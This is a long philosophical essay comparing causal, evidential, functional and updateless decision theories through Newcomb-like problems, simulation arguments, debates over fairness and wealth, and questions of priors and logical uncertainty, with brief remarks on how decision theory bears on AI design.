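A policy passes this test if shifting a little probability towards any act would not raise its expected utility. The best policy always passes, but much worse ones can too.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as though she had simulated Dorothea three times and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea's credence that she is one of the six simulations is 6/7. CDT accepts three policies for her: cooperating with probability 0, which is worth about 2.08 to her; with probability about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and with probability about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The third is the best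 of all possible policies and the second is the worst. CDT accepts the worst one because it lies at the minimum of the curve relating expected value to the probability of cooperating, where a tiny change in either direction makes almost no difference.

MacAskill's bomb has the same problem if the simulation also sees a bomb. An agent that expects to take the left box can infer that it is almost certainly the simulation, since the real person would find a bomb only after a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Taking the left box then saves the real person $100. But an agent that expects to pay the $100 thinks it is equally likely to be the person or the simulation, so it will pay if it values its life at more than $200. CDT therefore accepts either policy, depending on which one the agent expects to follow.

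The table shows the results of the same test on earlier problems, assuming that the predictor simulates the agent and is practically never wrong. Ruin again costs $1,000,000.

| Problem | Best policy | Does CDT with thirding also accept the opposite policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full box in view | Leave the thousand | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay the $100 | No |
| Virus, $100 million demanded to prevent a loss of $150 million | Refuse | No |
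| Blackmail, $1 demanded to prevent ruin | Refuse | Yes |
| Bomb in view | Take the left box | Yes |

So the argument helps least in the cases where critics find the updateless answer hardest to believe. An agent that starts out expecting to pay the blackmailer his dollar, or to pay $100 to avoid the bomb, will find no reason to change its mind.

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays because it might be a simulation must also doubt what Omega tells it. If the agent is a simulation whose choice matters, the coin really landed heads, although Omega has said tails. An agent that trusts Omega never to lie is certain the coin landed tails, so under CDT it keeps its $100.

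A test that poor policies can pass may still be useful in practice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a strong obstacle to finding or even approximating the best strategy for a forgetful agent. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) develops algorithms for such problems, using CDT and a matching way of forming beliefs to handle absent-minded choices.

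### Where the method fails

Sometimes CDT rejects the best policy whatever reasonable self-locating beliefs the agent has. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example about a bottle of wine. A demon has poisoned the wine if she predicted any nonzero chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But a CDT agent that expects to follow this policy prefers to drink. It is sure that the wine is good, so it would gain by drinking if it is the real agent. If it is the demon's simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway.

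The proof requires only that the agent give some credence to being any exact copy that exists, and none to being in situations that can't occur. The trouble comes from the demon's abrupt reaction. If she instead ran a thousand simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink about once in 200,000 times, and a CDT agent would accept it. Real predictors are more likely to work this way, because it is hard to detect an arbitrarily small chance that someone will do something.

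The other failure arises when the person and the simulation can't randomize independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor puts $3 in whichever box its simulation doesn't take. If the person and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If their coins always land the same way, the agent always takes the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But when the simulation takes neither, the predictor places the $3 at random. An agent that expects this also expects to gain 50 cents on average by taking a box, so CDT again rejects the best policy.

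### Predictors who don't simulate anyone

A predictor might base its prediction on the agent's genes or nervous expression. It seems odd to say that noticing a nervous expression creates a second person who might be the agent.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether an agent should think it might be some entity depends only on how that entity behaves, in which case the agent could treat anything sure to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself. They also note that ordinary self-locating beliefs can be too narrow. If the twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is. CDT may then reject cooperation, although the shoes don't affect how the twins decide. Generalised generalised thirding avoids this by letting an agent give credence to being something that doesn't share its observations.

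This rescues the policy, but it makes the credences hard to take seriously as beliefs. In a second version of the example with Dorothea, her credence that she is Theodora comes to 5/6. Infinitely many other weights would give her different credences and still lead CDT to accept the same policies. Evidence normally determines how confident someone should be about where she is, but these credences are chosen to make the agent's calculation agree with the slope of the policy's expected utility. Someone who doubts that policies matter after updating has little reason to adopt such beliefs.

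The approach also differs from FDT, which doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about who it is. As Cooper and colleagues explain, an agent that might be a simulation influences the prediction if it is one and its physical act if it isn't. An FDT agent treats its choice as determining both.

Even if the predictor runs a simulation, a critic can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows that it is conscious, so it knows that it is real. Defenders reply that if this knowledge affects the agent's choice, the simulation lacks something relevant and may predict badly. But an unconscious simulation could go through the same steps, wrongly conclude that it was conscious, and take both boxes just as the agent does. A better reply is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would also be conscious, though the critic can reject this substantial claim about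 minds.

With the usual sums, the critic has to be very confident that the agent is real, because a credence of one in a thousand that she is a simulation is enough to make her leave the $1,000. If the full box holds only $3,000, that credence must be above one in three. Someone who is 80% sure that she is real would therefore take both boxes. An updateless agent facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time would still leave the $1,000, because that policy has an expected value of $2,980, compared with $1,030 for taking both.

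### Whose money the agent wants

Descriptions of these problems usually say that the agent wants only money, without saying what it should want if it turns out to be a simulation. Suppose it cares only about what happens to itself, whether it is real or simulated. If it is the simulation, neither choice pays it anything. If it is real, taking both boxes gains it $1,000. It therefore takes both unless it is certain that it is the simulation. But if it gives that possibility a credence of one half, caring about the real agent's money about a thousandth as much as its own would be enough to make it take only one box.

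Wei Dai raised this problem while discussing the bomb. Suppose both the person and the simulation see a bomb. A selfish agent can reason that if it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter, because it will end as soon as it has chosen. If it is real, taking the left box will burn it to death. So it pays the $100. Dai finds that UDT can't produce this answer for a selfish agent. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one individual as "me", so in effect UDT forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. He considers this a problem for a theory of how people should choose, since people plausibly have such selfish values. He is less worried about AI systems, because he sees no point in giving them these values.

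Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed but pointed out that she had not done so. He thought she could rationally pay, given her values, and he didn't know how to answer her without showing that those values are somehow wrong. The commenter then suggested that she could follow UDT from that moment on, counting only the copies who had also failed to bind themselves and now saw a bomb. Dai replied that she would then no longer be selfish in the original sense, and that she might hesitate to adopt such an unfamiliar kind of selfishness.

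Selfish values can lead an agent to reject its earlier plan even when nobody predicts anything. Suppose a man knows that somebody will copy him and then offer one of the copies a choice between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two for the other copy. Beforehand, he doesn't know which copy he will be, so he wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops. Afterwards, the copy who has to choose would rather have one scoop himself. He already knows which copy he is, so no change to his self-locating beliefs can bring him back to the plan.

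A woman who leaves the thousand only because she might be a simulation is still choosing by her present beliefs and values, as the situation-based view recommends. If she learns that the predictor studied her face instead of simulating her, she will take both boxes. An updateless agent will still leave the thousand, as long as its policy would have shown in its face. The simulation argument can lead both views to the same choice in some cases, but it doesn't give people a reason to care about possibilities they have ruled out.

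## What it means for one way of choosing to do better

An agent that is certain it isn't a simulation still needs a reason to leave the thousand. Updateless theorists most often argue that agents who leave it end up richer, while situation-based theorists say the same of agents who take both boxes. Both claims are true because the two sides average over different groups of agents.

Schwarz describes two methods for judging how well a way of choosing does. We can compare agents that face the same choice, or we can also count how an agent's way of choosing affects which choices it faces. The results below are for the transparent boxes with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

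| | Agents who leave the thousand beside a full box | Agents who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings if the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Winnings if the box is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share who find the box full | 99% | 1% |
| Average over everyone who enters | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Agents who take both boxes do better when the box is full and no worse when it is empty, but on average they win only about a ninetieth as much. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A hospital can save a larger share of both its mild and its severe cases than a rival does, yet have a lower overall survival rate because more of its cases are severe. A patient should choose that hospital, since her choice won't change how ill she already is. But if the rival had fewer severe cases because its doctors were better at stopping mild ones from getting worse, the overall rate would be a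 better guide for someone in the early stages.

The contents of the box correspond to how ill the patient is. An agent's policy affects whether it finds a full box, so someone comparing policies should use the bottom row. Its act can't affect a box it is already looking at, so someone comparing acts by their effects should use the top row. The figures don't show which comparison should guide the agent.

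A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that the top row compares agents who exist with agents who don't, because if the predictor is perfect, nobody who would take both boxes ever finds a full one. Schwarz replied that his predictors can make mistakes. He grants the averages across a population, but he thinks a better test is how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He expects selfish CDT agents to do better on that test, though he says he can't prove that his test is better.

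### "Why aren't you rich?"

The argument from wealth is older than the updateless view. In the original Newcomb's problem, where the box is opaque, EDT agents usually leave with a million dollars and CDT agents with a thousand, as both sides expect. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper considered the question this raises for a causal theorist: if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? They answered, in a passage Meacham quotes, that if somebody predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded."

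Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it only shows that causal theorists are consistent. They already thought that taking one box was irrational, so they describe the million as a reward for irrationality. An evidential theorist will answer that if an act predictably comes with a million dollars, it is the rational act.

Gibbard and Harper also tried to turn the argument against EDT by making both boxes transparent. EDT agents then take both and usually leave with a thousand dollars, while people who would take one box whatever they saw usually leave with a million. If wealth shows who is rational, it counts against EDT too, and in favour of a way of choosing that looks crazy. This is a good reply to an evidential theorist, but it has no force against an updateless theorist, who thinks that leaving the thousand behind is right.

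Frank Arntzenius gave a different reply in 2008, with a case in which CDT agents expect to end up richer than EDT agents. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

A CDT agent ignores the announcement, because it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees every time. It expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game, or $7 in total. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox. If it hears that it will win, that bet pays $2 instead of $1, and if it hears that it will lose, that bet costs $1 instead of $2. It therefore expects to lose $7 over the series.

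Meacham concludes that the argument from wealth doesn't favour EDT over CDT, unless one excuses EDT because its agents could have avoided these losses by binding themselves. One could stop judging theories by wealth, or one could be dissatisfied with both theories, in which case the updateless view is a good fit. An updateless agent compares the policies of always betting on the Yankees and always betting on the Red Sox, and chooses the Yankees. It gains the $7 here and the million with either kind of box.

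Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this record. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter in case she adopted it and did worse. They also answer the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, using the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make this theory's followers rich, but we would still reject the theory because it does badly almost everywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has found such independent failures in FDT, so calling its winnings a reward for irrationality assumes what the critic has to prove.

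They add that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million, whatever their reason. Their claim that FDT wins therefore depends on separating predictors who treat agents fairly from those who don't.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best in every possible problem, since somebody could always punish agents for following a particular theory. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.

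Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means something closer to causation, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

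We could define a fair problem more exactly as one in which any two agents with the same policy for it have the same expected winnings. Newcomb's problem meets this definition if the predictor responds only to the agent's policy. But a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote as intuitively unfair also meets it. In that problem, somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result, but the FDT agent always loses because she always chooses as her copy does, while other agents can win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who faces his own copy, but they say they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way.

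Suppose somebody finds a way to exclude cases like this, so that an agent's policy determines its expected winnings in every remaining problem. An agent with accurate beliefs that chose the policy with the highest expected winnings could then never do worse than anyone else, so updateless agents would win every fair contest by definition. But a causal theorist could just as easily call a comparison fair only if everything outside the agents' control, including the contents of the boxes, is the same for each of them. CDT agents would then win by definition. Nobody has yet offered a definition of fairness that both sides could accept without first agreeing on who should win.

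### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz invented a case called Newcomb's Revenge to test the claim that people who take one box generally do better. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. The predictor has worked out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take one.

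Everyone, including FDT agents, takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. But Schwarz points out that people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. He thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched and equally fair, since each predictor gives a million dollars to people with a disposition she likes.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, the Revenge is unfair because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in another problem. They mention a very similar case, in which a mind reader pays people who would take both of Newcomb's boxes. The Revenge does differ from the original problem, where agents' prospects depend on how they would respond to the boxes in front of them. In the Revenge, everyone responds the same way and some still get a million dollars more. But this difference matters only to someone who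 already thinks that agents should be judged by how they would respond. In both problems, a causal theorist sees an agent whose choice can't change what is in the box.

Another reply, from one of Schwarz's readers, is that people seldom meet anyone like the predictor in the Revenge, but they constantly judge each other's character to decide whether to trust each other, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answers that this makes the case for FDT depend on a simple picture of what people want. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so a CDT agent with ordinary human values may be trustworthy too.

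The Revenge came up again in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A response from the same summer, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, argues that the case depends on deception. If the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent knows that it might be in a simulation run for the Revenge, it will take both boxes in the simulated Newcomb's problem and collect $1,001,000 in the real one. To make it lose, the predictor has to convince the simulation that it faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem. However, Schwarz's predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone. She could learn what the agent would do from its past choices, without deceiving it.

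*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also describes a mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills the box for people who would take one box in the original problem. FDT agents get $1,001,000 there and CDT agents get $1,000. The Revenge and the Apology cancel out if they are equally likely, which leaves FDT ahead because of its advantage in the original problem, but mirror-image problems need not be equally likely.

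An updateless agent can handle the Revenge without a definition of fairness, because it can include the case in its prior. Suppose the agent will meet either the original predictor or the Revenge predictor, both infallible, and let *r* be the chance that it meets the Revenge predictor. It will take both boxes in the Revenge regardless, so it only has to decide what to do in the original problem.

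Take one box there: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000

Take both there: (1 − *r*) × $1,000 + *r* × $1,001,000

Taking one box is the better policy as long as *r* is below a threshold just under 50%. If the Revenge is more likely than that, an updateless agent will take both boxes in the original problem too. Schwarz's case therefore refutes the claim that it always pays to be someone who takes one box, but the updateless view doesn't depend on that claim. The calculation also supports his point that we can't say which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

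### A miserable life or none

Schwarz's other example is aimed at FDT in particular. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, though he would still prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT, he reasons that his father would probably not have had him if FDT advised against having children, so he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives happily. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

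In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn argues that this case, which Schwarz named Procreation, is unfair because the father always follows FDT. Heighn proposes a reversed version in which the father followed CDT, and claims that FDT agents would then live happily while CDT agents would never exist. This doesn't quite work, because a father who followed CDT would probably have had no children, whichever theory they would have followed.

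Heighn's other version, in which father and child always follow the same theory, does separate FDT from CDT. FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents are mostly never born. Heighn counts this as a win for FDT. But if we compare only people who face the choice, the few CDT agents among them live better. If we count everyone who might have faced it, we have to include people who never existed and assign a value to not existing. Schwarz's man ranks existing above not existing, so this comparison is possible, but it is an odd way to judge which of two living people chose well.

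The example also depends on two features of FDT. The man doesn't update on the fact that he exists, and he treats his father's decision as an output of the same function he is using. An updateless agent that compared policies only by their causal effects would have no children, because its policy can't have influenced its father. The case is therefore stronger evidence against FDT's claim about functions than against choosing by policies.

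### Right acts and useful procedures

According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, much of this argument about winning confuses a standard for right acts with a procedure for choosing them. MacAskill gives the example of chess, where the standard of success is checkmating the opponent's king. A player who thought only about that would play badly, and she does better with rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still do more good by following simple rules such as almost never lying.

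MacAskill finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper: how much utility FDT agents get, the average result of facing the same problem repeatedly, and how well agents do in possible worlds other than their own. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly want the procedure that would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime. In that case, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are standards for judging acts directly.

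MacAskill also doubts that FDT would be the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on the world the agent lives in. If people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would want his child to follow any other procedure. No human could carry out the calculations that any of these theories require. MacAskill uses rules of thumb almost all the time and is glad to, because considering every possible act and state of the world would take him years.

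These are good objections to the claim that FDT is the best procedure for everyone, but they don't show that the two sides are answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a principle for deciding what to do, and an updateless theorist says that an act is right if the best policy contains it, which is an indirect standard for acts. MacAskill himself mentions rule-consequentialism, a moral theory with the same structure, which judges an act by whether it follows the best set of rules. A rule-consequentialist and a utilitarian can agree about the consequences of breaking a promise and still disagree about whether to break it.

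Demski's standard for UDT, expected utility under the prior, is precise, but it doesn't give the two sides a common measure of success. CDT also has a precise standard, and CDT agents do best by it. One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* calls it "not very interesting" that every decision theory is the best one according to itself.

### What an engineer should build

Schwarz suggests asking what kind of agent an engineer should build if she wants it to get as much utility as possible over its lifetime, which seems to avoid this problem. The engineer should consider how the agent's way of choosing affects the situations it faces, so she has a reason to prefer agents that refuse blackmail. But Schwarz says FDT still might not be the best design, since someone might be waiting to punish FDT agents. He would still prefer his CDT agent that cares about others.

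For some writers, the main reason to study decision theory is to work out how an AI should be designed to make choices. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein look for an ideal procedure that the designers of advanced AI systems could try to approximate. MacAskill also thinks AI design is a worthwhile project, but he expects the answer to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the agent's environment and computing power. The June 2026 essay treats AI design as a separate subject, on the grounds that decision theories are about which choices are rational, not how to program an AI.

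The engineer's question favours the updateless view partly because she usually designs the agent before anyone forecasts what it will do. If a predictor has already forecast what she will build and filled the agent's boxes, she is in the position of the CDT agent that rewrites itself after the 6 a.m. forecast. A causal engineer will then build an agent that takes both boxes, and an updateless engineer will build one that leaves the thousand. So the two engineers agree on what to build only when they can still influence the forecast.

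### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Some defenders of FDT deny that having a good disposition can be separated from making the right choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, rejects the idea that one should be the kind of person who takes one box but should take both when choosing. It argues that the people with that disposition are exactly the people who take one box, so nobody can have it and reliably act against it.

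The post supports this with a story about two identical rooms. An agent wakes up in one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and can't tell which. Taking a box wins $10,000 if the coin landed heads and costs $100 if it landed tails. The agent should take the box, for an expected gain of $4,950, and it makes no sense to ask what it should do if the coin landed tails, because it can't know how the coin landed. According to the post, a victim of counterfactual mugging is in the same position if Omega predicts by simulating the victim, and so is an agent facing MacAskill's bomb.

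One reader pointed out that this defence, like other arguments from simulation, doesn't cover a predictor who studies the agent's brain instead of simulating the agent. The link between dispositions and acts doesn't settle the matter either, because critics deny that a good disposition makes every act it produces good.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes that point with an example. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, who would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit thirty years after waking. She wakes only those people. An FDT agent that wakes will cut off its leg thirty years later, although by then nothing can undo its waking.

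Cutting off the leg is the better policy unless the leg is worth more than about 99.9% of what waking up is worth, by the same calculation as for the hitchhiker. Many people who would pay the driver would still refuse to cut off the leg, which suggests they would pay him mainly out of gratitude or to keep their word.

The essay also argues that FDT doesn't produce the most utility. Its weakest example is the claim that EDT agents tend to have better health when a hidden lesion causes both smoking and illness, because they smoke less. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT agents get ill as often as everyone else and also miss the pleasure of smoking. The essay makes a better objection when it points out that the argument from wealth assumes the most beneficial dispositions are also the most rational. Situation-based theorists deny this, so FDT's defenders have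 to argue for it.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that FDT does better in fair problems and that commitments matter a great deal in real life. In the discussion below it, one participant is puzzled that people who don't want to die in a desert prefer an algorithm that would leave them there. Another asks whether these people are judging the outcome of a single decision or of using an algorithm in general. This reader suggests that CDT identifies the rational act in a given situation, while FDT and UDT identify the rational algorithm across all situations, so a rational algorithm can sometimes produce an irrational act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 proposal for a theory of commitment, also starts from the observation that the two camps are trying to do different things.

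Separating the questions removes much of the dispute. Both sides can agree on every figure in the table, on which disposition is worth having before the forecast, and often on what to build. They still disagree about whether someone looking at a full box should take the thousand.

The two sides would advise her differently even if she already had the disposition they both think is worth having. Suppose she is strongly disposed to leave the thousand, and a free pill next to the boxes would remove this disposition for one minute. The predictor knew about the pill when making the forecast. Under MacAskill's global CDT, which judges dispositions and acts separately by their effects, the woman should swallow the pill and take both boxes, since this would make her $1,000 richer. An updateless theorist tells her to leave the pill alone, because people who would swallow it usually find the other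 box empty.

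## Which earlier standpoint should the policy be judged from

An updateless theorist advises against the pill because of what a person could have expected before the predictor made her forecast. In most of the problems so far, it doesn't matter which earlier moment we use, since the same policy is best an hour before the forecast and ten years before it. But people learn, and the policy that was best given someone's beliefs ten years ago may not have been best given their beliefs last week. Telling an agent to follow the policy that was best beforehand is incomplete until we specify which earlier beliefs to judge it by.

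### A coin tossed before the agent existed

Suppose Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging, tossed her coin in 1900 and it landed tails. Today she asks a man born in 1980 for $100. If the coin had landed heads, she would have given him $10,000, provided she predicted that he would have paid after tails. At school he read about the toss in an almanac he thought was 95% reliable, and last week he found a better record in an archive. The table gives the expected value of a policy of paying, calculated from his beliefs at four stages. Refusing has an expected value of $0 at every stage.

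| What he has to go on | Chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the toss | 50% | $4,950 |
| The almanac | 5% | $405 |
| The almanac and the archive | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| Omega's own report | 0% | −$100 |

Paying is the better policy under any beliefs that put the chance of heads above about 1%. So the man should pay if he judges by what he believed at school, and refuse if he judges by what he believed last week. He hadn't heard of Omega's offer at either time, so he can't choose between these standpoints by asking when he made his plan.

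Judging the policy by the agent's beliefs last week seems arbitrary. Using its first beliefs seems more principled, but those depend on what made the agent. If a designer looked up the result of the coin toss before building the agent and included it in those beliefs, an updateless agent that relied on them would refuse to pay. One could go back further, to probabilities based on no evidence, but the agent can't learn those probabilities from experience, and there are several competing principles for setting them.

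MacAskill's remarks about his child in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also illustrate how the best way to choose depends on what the person judging the choice knows. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes for her and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT, but if he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT.

### When the prior is mistaken

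Demski answered MacAskill's sandwich objection by pointing out that an updateless agent can follow a policy of ordering whichever sandwich she turns out to like. She then chooses just as an agent that updates would, so updateless agents do use what they learn. But the prior determines how they use it, and if the prior is badly wrong, later evidence may not correct the mistake.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an extreme example. An agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward agents whose policy on Earth is to refuse Omega. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. By its prior, a policy of paying is worth half of $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards would give, so it refuses if their reward is above $4,950.

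An agent that updated would ignore the lizards once it saw it was on Earth. The updateless agent sees this too, but the lizards reward it for what it would do on Earth, so this knowledge doesn't reduce their influence. A smaller initial probability helps only if the imagined reward is limited. If the agent gave Lizard World a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough to make it refuse.

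The case resembles the earlier objection about No-mega, but Demski draws a wider conclusion from it. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. When people say that UDT pays Omega, they assume that nothing else in the prior outweighs her offer.

His other example works with an ordinary prior. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If it had landed heads, she would have brought $10,000 every week. Judged from the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so UDT recommends paying forever. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 for a possibility it ruled out on the first day. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to have doubts by the hundredth week.

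He considers a rule under which the agent eventually takes every fact into account. At each moment, it judges policies by the beliefs it would have had if it had updated on everything up to an earlier point, which keeps moving forward. With a delay of ten years, for example, the agent would pay Omega for ten years and then stop. He doesn't firmly endorse the rule, and he imagines a critic objecting that an agent who expects to update later has a reason to bind itself now not to. The critic adds that UDT gives up money in the present situation only when it has a good reason.

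Demski answers that something can be a reason according to the prior without being a good reason. Suppose we want to give an AI system our own prior, and we have narrowed the candidates to two. The system could find out which is ours, and acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous. We would want it to learn the answer and drop the wrong candidate. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

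The need to choose a prior is a serious problem for the claim that UDT has a clear standard of success. Expected utility is a definite quantity once someone supplies the prior, but the agent also needs a standard for choosing between priors, and UDT's formula doesn't provide one. Every theory of learning needs starting assumptions, as an updateless theorist can point out, but an agent that updates stops giving weight to possibilities it has ruled out, so it can recover from mistakes that an updateless agent may keep acting on.

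### Situations nobody foresaw

UDT's first step is to list every policy, which requires a list of everything the agent might observe. Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters to explain why real agents can't make such a list. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is much smaller than it. She can't store an accurate model even of the actual world, so her prior may not include that world. If something happens that she never considered, the policy she would have chosen beforehand either gives no instruction or gives one that ignores what happened.

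Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a remedy and test it on a game of Chicken. One driver moves first and perfectly predicts how the other would respond. The second driver gets 0 if only the first swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy seems to be never to swerve, because the first driver will foresee this and swerve. But she hasn't considered that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. This occurs to her only when she sees that the first driver hasn't swerved.

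A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability *p* it should have given to such drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would then have been best:

Never swerve: −10*p*

Swerve if he keeps coming: −1

The woman should swerve if *p* is above 10%. If she decides that it should have been 50%, she loses 1 by swerving and an average of 5 by never swerving. If she decides on 5%, she keeps going and crashes, even though she can tell that this driver won't swerve, because an ordinary driver would have foreseen her policy and swerved. The proposal lets her correct her prior for what she left out, but it is still an updateless theory and has the usual uncomfortable results.

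It also gives other people a way to exploit her. Suppose she would settle on a probability above 10%. An ordinary driver can predict that if he keeps coming, she will think of the reckless drivers and swerve, so he keeps coming and she gets −1. A closed-minded driver would have got 0 against him. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both prevent this and recommend the best policy by the revised prior, and they would rather accept some exploitation.

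They leave open how to set the revised probabilities. One popular suggestion is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities the same when adding a new one, but they report the objection that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Another option is to keep one prior throughout and divide its possibilities more finely as new ideas come up. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory, understood this way, is well suited to new possibilities, though many people think it can't cope with them. Even if she is right, the woman on the road still has to decide how much of her original probability belonged to reckless drivers, and her life may depend on whether it was more or less than 10%.

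### Coins fixed by mathematics

Omega could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. She asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even, she pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid her had it been odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent can reasonably assign a probability of one half to odd and to even. This is called logical uncertainty, because the answer follows from things the agent already accepts but hasn't yet worked through. With these probabilities, a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

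Unlike a coin that landed tails but could have landed heads, an odd digit could never have been even. An updateless agent that wants to pay must therefore give half its weight to a case it has proved impossible, because it once hadn't calculated the digit. The argument from binding is as strong as in the coin case, since the agent would have bound itself to pay before doing the calculation, but it is harder to say what the agent would be giving up its money for.

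It is also harder to say how much mathematical knowledge the agent should set aside. Few people would pay Omega because the first digit of pi might have been even, though someone who had never heard of pi might have given that a chance of one half too. An agent that set aside everything it had worked out couldn't compare policies, because it wouldn't know that $10,000 is more than $100. Demski and Garrabrant list extending UDT to logical uncertainty among the main open problems in decision theory.

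In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a reader proposes that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. They would then pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse after working out a digit of pi. The reader accepts that they would lose some money this way, in return for never having a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubts that the line between the two is sharp. An agent that reads the digit off a calculator has made an observation, but it has learned a mathematical fact. It seems odd that it should pay in this case but refuse if it had worked out the digit in its head. Soto is more worried that other agents won't draw the line in the same place, and may gain an advantage over agents that follow the proposal.

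### Choosing from an early state of belief

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes judging policies from a standpoint that is early but not completely ignorant. He uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent chooses in three steps:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
2. Use these early probabilities to pick a policy, which here is a rule for turning the inductor's later probabilities into an act.
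3. Run the inductor for much longer, then apply the rule.

The number of steps in the first stage might be only the logarithm of the total. An agent that runs its inductor for a million steps would then choose its policy after about twenty. It can use everything it learns later, but only as that policy specifies.

This agent pays Omega when the digit is too hard to calculate in the first stage. It takes only the opaque box from a predictor it could simulate, as long as it picks its policy early enough for the predictor to work out what that policy is. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, since paying would not make termites less likely.

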